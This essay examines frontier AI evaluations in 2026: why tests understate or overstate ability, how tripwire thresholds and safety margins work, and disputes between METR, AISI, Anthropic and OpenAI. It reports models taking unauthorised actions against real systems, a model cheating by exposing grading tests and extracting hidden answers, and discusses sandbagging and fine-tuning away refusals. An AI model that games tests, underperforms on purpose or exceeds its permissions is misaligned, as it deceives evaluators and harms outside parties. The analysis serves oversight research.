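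Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation, in which he wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and didn't mention a test result.

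Amodei had already changed his mind about the pace of development by September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies should slow down so safety work could keep up. METR's November assessment may have strengthened that view, since it bore directly on the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research. But Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary choice to meet a higher standard, and there is no public evidence that METR's finding caused it.

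Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commercial effect may be substantial, but the effect on dangerous capabilities looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median postponement of those capabilities of two to three days, because other research continues during the delay. At that rate, each week without pretraining postpones them by half a day at most. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and any such forecast rests on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds up.

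The same forecasters expect a larger effect from another of Anthropic's voluntary measures, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model to enhance the capabilities of later ones. They estimate that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated. It would have more effect than the six-week delay because it would apply to each new model, not just once.

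### What triggered each slowdown

The developer made the decision in every case in this table.

| Slowdown in 2026 | Trigger | Part played by outsiders | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training, February | Signs of cheating that staff noticed during training | None reported | One run went back three days |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments, April | Judgment that checks had fallen behind | None reported | Flawed environments left use until Anthropic fixed them |
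| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, July | Incident | None reported in the decision | Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning, summer | Incidents | AISI reported one of them | Some environments stopped for weeks, with no published computing figures |
| OpenAI restricts Astra, 7 August | Capability tests | Outside testing was to follow | Computing largely moved to other models |
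| OpenAI holds its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Incident and capability tests | None reported in the decision | Smaller runs continued |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Judgment | None reported in the decision | One large run started late, while other research continued |

Incidents did more than test scores to reduce training. OpenAI's July pause, which followed an incident, sharply cut its computing for reinforcement learning, while the restrictions after the August test result mostly redirected it. Because of the incident, staff were already building more secure research environments when the August result came. Without the incident, a similar result might have met more resistance, or caused a longer delay because no secure environment was ready.

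These incidents happened during cyber evaluations, so testing did lead to pauses, but only after the kind of harm that a tripwire is meant to prevent. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic learned that their safeguards were inadequate after models had broken into other people's systems.

The evidence about what slowed, and by how much, comes almost entirely from the companies. OpenAI published percentages for part of its computing, which is more than Anthropic has done for its pauses. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's researchers also moved their work elsewhere. Cotra argues that companies should keep slowing down on their own when safety requires it, but that their public claims about risk are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove.

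Outside testing might have changed the debate over OpenAI's August restart if it had come earlier. OpenAI had tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be correct. When AISI published, OpenAI had already released Astra and had restarted its largest training run a month earlier.

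AISI's report of 4 August is the closest an outside evaluator has come to stopping training. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access. Anthropic cites that incident, along with three of its own, in explaining the changes it made that month, including the pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning. AISI's finding therefore contributed to a partial pause but was not the only cause, and AISI had no power to order one. AISI was also reporting something a model had done, which is harder for a developer to dispute than an estimate of what a model might be able to do.

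## Why is drawing out a model's full ability contested?

An estimate of what a model can do is easy to dispute because it depends on how hard the testers tried. Solving a task in a fair test shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have run out of time, lacked a tool, refused to help, or lost marks to a bug in the scoring software. A test score is therefore normally a lower bound on ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and what the model could achieve with the best available methods for drawing out its ability.

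METR's early guidelines on elicitation (2024) distinguish "spurious" failures, which have an easy fix, from "real" failures, which have no obvious fix. Spurious failures include faulty code cutting off the task instructions, or a model submitting its answer without checking it. Muddled reasoning about a difficult concept is a real failure. METR told testers to fix every spurious failure and rerun the task, or else count the run as a success. Testers who leave spurious failures in will report a lower score, and readers can't tell from the score alone that this has happened.

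Some scores overstate a model's ability. AISI warns that this can happen when testers tune a model's prompts and tools on the same tasks they later use to score it, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. A model may also have memorised the solutions from its training data.

### How much does each method add?

The simplest methods are to reword the prompt and to give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Testers can also build a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop, carries out its commands and shows it the results. They can let the model work longer or try again. With deeper access, they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, either to improve at relevant tasks or to stop refusing.

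McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) measured how extra working time and repeated answers affected six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They measured working time in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The gains below are averages, in percentage points or the benchmark's own points.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
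|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

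Letting the models answer again on SWE-Bench Pro added 14 points. A tester who had raised only the token budget would have missed this gain and concluded that the models were near their limit. The FrontierMath figures are less certain because the study used only 12 problems and the gain from a larger budget varied widely between models.

The gains from repeated answers should be interpreted carefully, because the study counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. That is reasonable for hacking, where attackers know when they have broken in, but less so for biology, where a novice with twenty laboratory protocols may not be able to tell which one works. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't.

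Even a weak model can be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts (1 − 0.95¹²). Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that some targets prevent repeated attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. They also found that eight hours of computing on one advanced chip could raise an agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting level. This shows that elicitation can take little computing, but because they used an older open model on tasks from a high-school hacking competition, it doesn't show how much today's frontier models would gain.

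For current models, the largest reported effects are in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that frontier models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increases from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the larger budget. Work that takes a person an hour typically takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions, so a fixed budget first cuts off the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for a threshold.

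Better scaffolds seem to add much less. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared two commercial coding agents with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Codex in 14.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5. In a preliminary test, quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the result. Extra computing time may therefore help less on METR's software tasks than on AISI's cyber tasks.

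When a model refuses to answer, removing its refusals can matter more than anything else. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary version scored zero on questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the team trained it to comply and to research biology with a web browser, it scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%.

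The same approach barely improved the model's hacking scores, because the model already complied with the hacking tests and seldom chose to use the browser. The team tried three more methods, including having the model generate several next steps and pick the best, but none added more than four points. An evaluator who concluded from the biology tests that refusals hide most of a model's ability would have been wrong about cybersecurity.

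Earlier studies are now mainly of historical interest. METR (2024) found that OpenAI's training after pretraining raised the success rate of GPT-4 agents from about 5% to 30% on a mixed set of tasks. METR's better prompts, tools and extra computing then added 8 points, within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated that some improvements of this kind help as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training, at less than 1% of the cost. METR's 2026 result fits its older finding that scaffolds add little to a well-trained model, but newer models make much better use of long working times.

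### Who benefits from a weak test?

Under a simple tripwire, a developer that spends more on drawing out a model's full ability makes a restriction more likely. If the best result counts, another round of work can raise the score or leave it unchanged but can't lower it, so the only change it can make to the finding is from "not crossed" to "crossed". In an example protocol for testing whether models can act autonomously, METR (2024) warned that developers updating their tests might face "intense pressures" to get the result they wanted, and would have ample opportunity to do so.

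The price of tokens hardly justifies a weak test. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. Expert time is scarcer. AISI has described quick automated tests that take a few days but give low confidence, and deep testing that takes several weeks, longer than many outside testers get before a launch.

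A developer can stop elicitation early without deceiving anyone, because nobody has agreed how much effort is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that a model's score can always be improved, and calls the right amount of effort an open question. A manager could sincerely decide that two more weeks of elicitation aren't worth a delay, but might decide differently if those two weeks could clear the model for release.

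No public evidence shows that a developer has deliberately run weak tests to stay below a threshold. Some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2024 lacked basic techniques, but that could have been an oversight. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is evidence of real effort, since the team imagined an attacker with millions of dollars of computing time and used the company's most effective internal training methods. But OpenAI also decided when to stop, and the result helped justify releasing the model.

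Developers have a longer-term reason to test well. Once a model is public, users start looking for new ways to draw out its abilities, and what they find may show that the developer released it without adequate safeguards. The embarrassment would be greatest for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall. This risk discourages poor testing, but a manager with a launch next week may care more about meeting the date.

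### Who benefits from a high score?

Customers often want the abilities that worry safety teams. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, is both a selling point and a cyber risk, so a developer has a reason to elicit it strongly for a product launch and weakly for a safety assessment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) discusses selective testing in both directions. Some developers have reported dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards in place, which can make the models look less dangerous than they would be after a jailbreak. On general benchmarks, companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular test, or compared their scores with competitors' out-of-date scores.

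Readers could therefore compare a developer's launch benchmarks with its safety tests. If a launch benchmark allowed the model ten attempts and a large token budget, while the safety test allowed one attempt and a small budget, the developer should explain why.

Outside evaluators can also gain from high scores, because an alarming result attracts attention and strengthens the case for funding more tests. AISI's finding that cyber evaluations need much larger budgets is also an argument for giving AISI more money. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and both AISI and METR have published results that weaken the case for expensive elicitation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and several of their co-authors work at AISI, and they reported that extra tokens hardly helped on three of their five main benchmarks.

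Another objection to strong elicitation, raised by some people who worry about AI risk, is that it makes models more capable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that evaluators either miss important capabilities, and so create false confidence, or publicly do competitive work on improving models. This dilemma applies to anyone who publishes a new technique, but much less to someone who publishes only a score. Wallace and colleagues described their methods in general terms and did not release the modified model.

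### A score of 35% against a threshold of 50%

Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it can solve half of 100 hacking tasks. It solves 35, but the testers think better elicitation might let it solve 20 more. The right verdict is "unsure" rather than "not crossed", because the model might be able to solve 55. The verdict can't yet be "crossed", because nobody has shown that the model can solve the extra 20.

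A developer can use a safety margin to decide what to do in the meantime. With a threshold of 50% and a margin of 20 points, the developer must act once the measured score reaches 30%. The developer must therefore treat the model, at 35%, as having crossed the threshold, even though the evidence doesn't settle whether it has. With a margin of only 10 points, the developer wouldn't have to act until the score reached 40%, and the model would pass despite the testers' own estimate of how much ability they might have missed.

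Chance makes it even harder to clear a model. With 100 tasks, a score of 35% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 44%. Under METR's 2024 protocol, testers adjust the score for gains from later elicitation before comparing it with the threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, they must either run the tasks again or treat the model as over the threshold. With a 20-point adjustment and a 95% interval, a model would have to score 21% or less to stay below a 50% threshold, because the interval for a score of 21% reaches about 29%, and adding 20 points gives 49%.

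A margin this large could hold back many harmless models. But if a missed crossing is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, even a 6% chance that better elicitation would add the missing 15 points justifies acting.

The margin can also reverse the developer's incentive if evaluators reduce it for thorough elicitation. Suppose the team spends another month on elicitation, the score rises only to 38%, and an outside team can't improve it further. The evaluators might then cut the margin from 20 points to 5. Leaving chance aside, the adjusted score would be 43%, and the developer could go ahead. If it had stopped at 35%, it would still face the restriction. This works only if someone other than the developer sets the margin, since the developer could otherwise choose a small one without doing the extra month's work.

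### Standards for effort, and forecasts of what testers missed

Developers who set tripwires must decide how much elicitation is enough, and one approach is to match the effort they expect from attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the version in the EU's code of practice. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use.

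This gives testers a reason to stop, since a test of the risk from novices need not include a training method that only a government could afford. But somebody still has to estimate attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 75% on this point. The framework clearly linked the testers' effort to attackers' resources, but it didn't describe those resources in much detail or specify how much computing to use for fine-tuning.

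AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* concentrates on how testers work. Its checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot, fixing glaring failures and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. AISI's researchers also tell each other about failed attempts, so colleagues don't repeat them. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, which is fair, but it means two competent teams could follow the same checklist and get different scores.

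METR's 2024 guidelines included a way to catch weak attempts to draw out a model's ability. Testers would declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin was large enough. Ideally, another team would later try to beat their score. A developer that expected such a challenge would gain much less from stopping early.

Forecasting could reduce the computing needed for thorough tests. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cyber tasks. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, so the forecast for 100 million tokens would be about 35%. The forecast would be wrong if the model reached its limit or found a better strategy. AISI is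 therefore also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra computing still lets the model solve harder tasks.

Techniques that nobody has invented yet are harder to forecast. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, an early attempt, measured each improvement by how much extra computing power in training would produce the same gain. The Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a buffer for later techniques, treating results as valid for a limited time, or both. A time limit is more dependable when nobody knows how large the buffer should be, but it helps only if the developer can still change the model's safeguards after release.

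### What a report has to disclose

A score of 35% means little unless readers know how the testers obtained it. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of 28 questions for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Which questions apply depends partly on whether people or a model graded the answers and whether the testers used a human baseline. The questions on elicitation cover which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and which techniques they tried. Others cover what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability and whether the developer set that threshold in advance. The checklist also covers how well the developer expects models to perform in the near future and how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

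Some answers could help an attacker. STREAM proposes that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, and publish a statement from that party.

STREAM assesses the quality of the report, not the test itself. A developer could follow it perfectly while disclosing that it had made only one short attempt to draw out the model's full ability. That would still be an improvement, because outsiders could discount the score. McFadyen and colleagues would also have evaluators report performance across a range of computing budgets. A score of 35% with 2 million tokens would alarm readers much more if the model was still improving at that point than if it had stopped improving at 500,000.

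The same problem affects academic research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines what it calls the "publication elicitation gap" in five applied fields. Papers may understate what current models can do because publication is slow, researchers have limited access to models, or the papers omit test details. A developer or regulator who relies on published papers to decide whether a capability is near would repeat any such errors.

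### When a model might be holding back

Ordinary elicitation assumes the model is trying to do well, but a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Somebody could have trained it to fail certain tests, or it could have learned that a high score leads to restrictions or further training.

Sandbagging makes a low score much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance before a test that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always scores low, and a model with it scores low 10% of the time through bad luck or poor elicitation. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). If a capable model also holds back in 20% of cases, it scores low 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and a low score reduces the chance only to about 22% (0.28 ÷ 1.28).

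A safety margin based on ordinary elicitation won't cover a model that deliberately underperforms. More tokens and better tools help a model that is trying, but one that is holding back can fail as easily with 50 million tokens as with 2 million. Testers might mistake the apparent plateau in its performance for the limit of its ability. A high score is more reliable, because a model can't break into a computer without knowing how, unless it cheats or has memorised the answer.

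Testers can vary the prompts, compare results from different kinds of test, and look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves hard ones. Fine-tuning on similar tasks also makes it harder for a model to keep failing, since the training rewards success. METR suggested trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. If testers who don't know the phrase can't recover the ability, their methods might miss it in other models too. Recovering it would be less conclusive evidence that the methods work, because a model that had learned to hide its abilities on its own might do so in a way the researchers didn't think to imitate.

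## What happens to a measurement when it decides whether a line is crossed?

A model can also spoil a test by cheating. When OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment and using a method that the task forbids as cheating. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the tests METR would grade it with. On another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

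The table shows METR's estimates of the model's time horizon under different ways of scoring those attempts. The last column shows whether each estimate would cross a hypothetical tripwire of 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not crossed |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed |
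| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Crossed |

For any threshold between 11.3 and 270 hours, a 24-fold range, whether the model crosses the line would depend on the scoring rule. Even METR's standard rule doesn't clearly put the model below the line, because the interval extends to 40 hours. Under the cautious protocol that METR proposed in 2024, testers would have to run more tasks or treat the model as having crossed the line.

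Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a skilled person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (3 of 10), 50% if the testers exclude the cheating attempts (3 of 6), and 70% if cheating counts as success (7 of 10). The same ten attempts therefore put its 50% time horizon below, at or above 40 hours, respectively.

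METR normally scores cheating as failure because a model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task. But this rule can understate the model's ability, since it might have done the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. It also gives a developer near a tripwire a reason to tolerate cheating, because more cheating means a lower score. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the exploit takes skill that might matter for a cybersecurity threshold. Leaving the attempts out avoids counting them as either success or failure, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. As a result, the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

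METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest was far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and the rate of cheating can vary with the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions. METR used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

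That conclusion was probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than a working test would have provided. The company under assessment supplied the benchmark scores. The trend is a reliable guide to ordinary models but not to those that depart from it, which are the models a tripwire is most needed to catch.

### Anthropic's threshold, from February to November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research led to a longer dispute. In February, the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite of AI research problems. It scored 0.613 on a second suite, where Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would mean the model could not match an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer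 had chosen 0.6 by judgment.

When a model scores above a line of this kind, the test can no longer rule out that it could replace a researcher, but this doesn't prove that it can. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether better software and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

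The survey was weaker than that summary suggests. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing answer as a no.

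Anthropic did not follow up with the other eleven as it did with the five, so the count could change in only one direction. Some of the eleven may also have misread the question. METR, which received only summaries of the conversations with the five, saw no reason to think that the company had strongly pressured them.

The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest one was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%, so a company can't conclude from it that the chance is "very low". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also thought the wording might have influenced the answers, because the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

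METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's argument in the report that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research. Progress might speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use isn't available when a developer decides whether to release a model. Anthropic reached the right conclusion in February, but according to METR, the argument Anthropic published did not establish it.

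In the same report, Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that its rate of progress had been fairly steady over the previous year. METR later dated the start of the faster trend to October 2025, which suggests that the company's monitoring had missed about four months of it.

By August, the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's public answer was "not yet by a factor of 2", but the private version of its report expressed less certainty. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

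METR was right about that, because an estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% short of the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. The public did at least learn that the company had become less confident. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report's explanation that the most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

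METR published its own findings on 5 November. Its main figure came from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

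METR also used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's comparison includes the fastest sustained progress the company had seen without much help from AI. If that progress was, for example, 10% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.73 (1.9 ÷ 1.1), which puts the company clearly below the threshold again. METR acknowledged that a slow period before late 2025 might have exaggerated the later increase. However, newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

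The cause of the speed-up also matters because the policy counts a doubling only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on X that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

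On the same day, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed what both organisations call an early warning threshold. "Plausible" is a low bar, though, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed at that time. Cotra took the bolder view that it had been crossed by November. She hadn't seen the redacted evidence, although METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

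Anthropic announced its own conclusion in documents for its planned share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, five days after METR's findings, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

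The two statements are consistent because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company observes or expects, and a company can expect faster progress from models it hasn't finished. Zinner gives a good reason for including expectations. A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is over, so a company that waits for the trend makes its safety decision too late.

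However, an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept them from the public.

The November decision is some evidence that the tripwire worked, because Anthropic ruled against itself when it could have gone on writing "may imminently meet" for some time, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. Three things weaken that evidence a little. Crossing the line committed Anthropic to security and monitoring work, not a halt, and a company can admit to crossing a threshold more easily when the consequences are modest. Investors can also sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus, so staying silent carried legal risk. Finally, because the decision relied on expected progress, Anthropic didn't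 have to withdraw its August finding.

### How to choose a low number without inventing one

A developer with several sound ways to estimate the same quantity can bias the result just by choosing which one to report. Suppose five analysts produce equally defensible estimates, each independent and normally distributed around the true value. On average, the lowest of the five will be about 1.16 standard deviations below the true value.

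This can easily change whether a result falls above or below a threshold of 2. Suppose the true acceleration is 2.3 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3. A single estimate chosen in advance has a 16% chance of falling below 2. With five estimates, the chance that at least one falls below 2 is 58% (1 − 0.84⁵), and the lowest averages 1.95 (2.3 − 1.16 × 0.3). A company that had crossed the threshold but always reported the lowest estimate would usually report a result below it, even though every number it published came from a respectable method.

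More analyses make the problem worse, but slowly. The lowest of ten lies about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean.

Real analyses are rarely independent, because they use much of the same data and share its errors. If every pair of the five analyses has a correlation of 0.75, the average shortfall is 0.58 standard deviations, half what it would be if they were independent. The lowest estimate in the example would then average about 2.13, still above the threshold. Selective reporting is most dangerous when the methods use different assumptions and nobody can tell which assumption is right.

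METR's study of Anthropic came close to that situation. Its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A company free to choose among them could have reported that AI research had barely sped up, or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR published its preferred estimate together with the range, which protects readers from that kind of selection. There is no public evidence that Anthropic chose its August figure of 1.97 from a set of alternatives because it was low, and a company that wanted a comfortable margin would probably have chosen a lower one.

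An evaluator who wanted attention or funding could likewise report only the highest of several estimates. The highest of five estimates is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a reader should be as suspicious of a single alarming figure as of a single reassuring one.

Revision before publication can also remove evidence of a company's mistakes, even when everyone involved is trying to improve the work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 and six in an earlier draft. Anthropic had fixed many of them after METR pointed them out, which improved the public risk report. But readers who counted the remaining issues would have overestimated how well the company reasoned without help. For the February 2026 report, METR published both its original review and an updated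 one that took account of expected corrections, and advised people to read the original review.

### When the tests run out

Testers estimate a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. They can locate the 50% point fairly well if the model solves most short tasks and fails most long ones. Once the model solves nearly all the tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the longest ones, and its position depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few results.

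METR's tasks reached this stage with Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, METR thought the tasks could still identify a model much more capable than the best publicly known ones, but were no longer good enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation. Testers could therefore still use them to detect a sudden jump in capability, but not to decide whether a model was slightly above or below a line.

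Biology tests have become too easy in much the same way. In Anthropic's February results, Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four selected LAB-Bench tasks. Every Claude model the company compared beat human experts on a set of virology questions with images, so Anthropic now reports that score only to show the trend. These results could justify strong safeguards against misuse by novices, which Opus 4.6 already had. They can't do much to answer the next question, which is whether a model could help a well-resourced team create a novel weapon.

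Replacing a saturated test creates other difficulties. For the August report, Anthropic used CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Mowshowitz (thezvi) relays in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought a model scoring 85% would be able to replace its research staff.

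Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. This keeps the test useful for longer but makes the scores easy to misread. If the company had removed 40 of 100 original problems, a model that could solve those and 62.8% of the rest would have solved about 78 in total. So 62.8% is not the share of ordinary research problems that the model can diagnose, and whether 85% is the right threshold depends on how many easy problems the company removed.

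A developer can benefit from saturated tests without sabotaging them if a model is presumed to be below the threshold until someone shows otherwise. When the strongest tests stop working, there is less evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, even as models become more capable. If the developer must instead show that the model is below the threshold, a saturated test leads to more safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test.

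Anthropic has followed the cautious rule at least once. It tested whether access to Claude Opus 4 helped people draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with the model scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, against 25% for those with only the internet. That is 2.53 times as high, below the line Anthropic had set at 2.8. But the uncertainty in the 63% gives a range of about 2 to 3, so the trial couldn't show whether the model had crossed the line. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, because other evidence had left it unwilling to rule out the need for them. The safeguards were expensive but let it release the model, so this tested its caution less than a similarly close result on a threshold that required a halt would have.

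### Vague thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires judgments that no benchmark can settle. It must be "plausible" that automation accounts for a "substantial" part of the doubling, and the trend must seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Two careful people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

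Some vagueness in a threshold can be useful. Developers can train models to do well or badly on a precise test, and the test can miss the danger. A threshold of "85% on CoBench" would be easy to apply, but Anthropic could cross it with a model that was only good at diagnosing old problems, or stay below it with one that was transforming the company's research in other ways. A broad description of the harm lets the people in charge respond to evidence that nobody foresaw.

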